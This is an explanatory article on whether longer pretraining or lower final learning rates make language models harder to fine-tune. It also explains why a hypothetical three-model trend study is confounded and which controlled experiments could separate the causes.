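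Some of OPT-30B's gain on MMLU may still come from new knowledge. The OPT-IML collection has about 18 million examples, far more text than Alpaca, and many of them are question-answering tasks. Scoring OPT-30B on answer text before and after tuning would measure directly how much of the gain is new knowledge, but nobody seems to have done this. Pythia-6.9B, which has the same token budget and fewer parameters, scored 37.7% on answer text, so OPT-30B probably had most of the knowledge behind its 43.2% before tuning.

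### Can more pretraining make fine-tuning harder?

Extra pretraining can lower a model's score after fine-tuning even while it improves the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from Ai2, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants. For each checkpoint they picked the learning rate that gave the best result on instructions, and averaged three runs.

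The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, an automated test of following instructions. It also scored about 2% lower on general tests such as ARC, falling to about the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion.

Llama-2-7B is probably not affected by the decline seen in OLMo-1B. That decline began at about 2.5 trillion pretraining tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, whereas Llama-2-7B was trained on about 300 per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no decline in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the threshold depended on tokens per parameter, which they did not test, a 6.7-billion-parameter model would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens.

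Springer and colleagues point out a flaw in their OLMo-1B comparison. All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in number of training tokens. The team therefore trained small models from scratch, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of C4, and ended every run with a learning rate of zero.

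Adding the same amount of random noise to the finished weights did more damage to models with more pretraining, as measured by perplexity on C4. The 30-million-parameter models were then fine-tuned on six datasets, with the best learning rate chosen for each. Beyond a certain number of pretraining tokens, extra pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting C4 text for four of the six datasets. For two of them, it also made the model worse on the task it was fine-tuned on.

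A simplified model in the same paper shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network of width d learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and then random noise of size γ hits its weights. If σₙ is the strength of the nth feature, learning it changes the expected loss after the noise by at least

$$\left(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n\right)\sigma_n$$

Learning the feature removes σₙ² of error, but noise then distorts that feature, which adds 2dγ²σₙ. Learning it can therefore lower the loss only if σₙ exceeds 2dγ², which is 0.5 when d = 100 and γ = 0.05. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by up to 0.24, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Only weak features remain to be learned late in training, so more training makes the disturbed network worse. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning, which isn't random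 noise, when the new task differs enough from the old one.

### The learning rate as the culprit

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to how developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. Their argument depends on sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. In simple training setups, sharpness grows until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Lowering η raises this limit, so the model can settle in a sharper region, where a fine-tuning step of a given size does more harm.

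The developers of SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose when it fell. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models have 1 to 3 billion parameters. Token count may also still be part of the explanation, because longer pretraining made the weights more fragile in the small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch, even though every learning rate fell to zero.

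The two explanations, pretraining token count and final learning rate, lead to different predictions for Meta's models. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B both finished pretraining at a learning rate of 0.00003, while OPT-6.7B finished at 0.000012. If the final learning rate matters most, OPT-6.7B could be the most fragile of the three despite having processed the fewest tokens.

Other work supports parts of both accounts. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuned language models less stable, meaning that a small disturbance early in fine-tuning led to a quite different final model. The experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lowered sharpness with a higher peak learning rate or an optimizer designed to avoid narrow valleys in the loss. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026),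 gradually switching from pretraining text to instructions reduced the harm, as did mixing in some pretraining text throughout. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that still does well on the new task. In their tests, models tuned at lower rates kept more general ability at the same tuning loss.

### A study that finds a trend

Suppose a research group fine-tunes OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B on the same 10,000 medical questions with identical LoRA settings, and the tuned models score 41%, 52% and 60% on new questions (invented numbers). The group plots the scores against the logarithm of pretraining tokens and fits a line that rises about 7 points per doubling, with an R² of 0.996. It concludes that more pretraining makes models learn medicine better from fine-tuning.

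Release dates fit the scores just as well as token counts do. LLaMA-7B came out 9 months after OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B 14 months after, and a line fitted to the scores by release date has an R² of 0.995. With three models, almost anything that rises at a similar pace will seem to explain the scores. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds would make each score more precise, but there would still be only three base models.

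Several other differences rise or change along with the token count, and each could affect the result:

| Difference | OPT-6.7B to LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-7B to Llama-2-7B | How it could change the fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 3.3 times as many | Twice as many | The effect the group wants to measure |
| Corpus | More academic text and code | New mixture, undisclosed | Different medical knowledge at the start |
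| Tokenizer | Changed | Same | The same questions become different numbers of tokens |
| Context length | About the same | Doubled | Long questions may not fit in the older models |
| Design and dropout | Changed | Nearly the same | The same LoRA settings train different parts |
| Final learning rate | 2.5 times as high | Same | Fine-tuning may do less damage |
| Lettered questions | From chance to some skill | Much better | Higher scores without more medical knowledge |

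The same fine-tuning settings can also affect the models differently. OPT's feed-forward step has two weight matrices and LLaMA's has three narrower ones, so LoRA at the same rank trains about 10% more parameters in that step for LLaMA. A learning rate that suits one model may also be too high for another. In *QLoRA*, most settings chosen for the 7B LLaMA also worked for the larger versions, but the learning rate and batch size did not. The group should tune the learning rate for each base model, as Springer and colleagues did for each checkpoint.

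### Separating the causes

To test the effect of pretraining token count alone, the group could fine-tune checkpoints of one model taken after 300 billion, 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The best checkpoints would come from a run like SmolLM3's, before the learning rate starts to fall, so that only the token count differs.

Another option is Kandpal and colleagues' two Comma models, which share one mixture and match the token counts of LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B. Both runs completed their schedules. If the tuned Comma models scored 55% and 58%, doubling the tokens would account for about 3 of the 8 points between the two Meta models, and the remaining 5 or so would have some other cause. This estimate would be rough for the same reasons as the earlier one from the Comma models' MMLU scores.

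Testing the effect of the corpus would require models with the same design and token budget but different text, such as the 7B models from *DataComp-LM*. Testing the effect of the design would require models with different designs but the same text and token budget. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 such models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rate, and changed only details of the design and the context length. They then trained each model on 10 billion more tokens of long documents and tested how well it handled long inputs.

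After the extra training, scores on HELMET, a test of long inputs, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The models had looked nearly alike before it, and their average results on 16 ordinary benchmarks explained only 17% of the variation in HELMET scores. In a check of two of the designs, the gap between them persisted after 2 trillion pretraining tokens.

Most research on extending context length starts from Llama models, but nobody outside Meta could tell from the downloaded models whether Llama 3 extended so well because of its training text or its design. In the experiment, the Llama 3 design was still among the best when trained on the same text as the other designs, so Bertsch and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to design.
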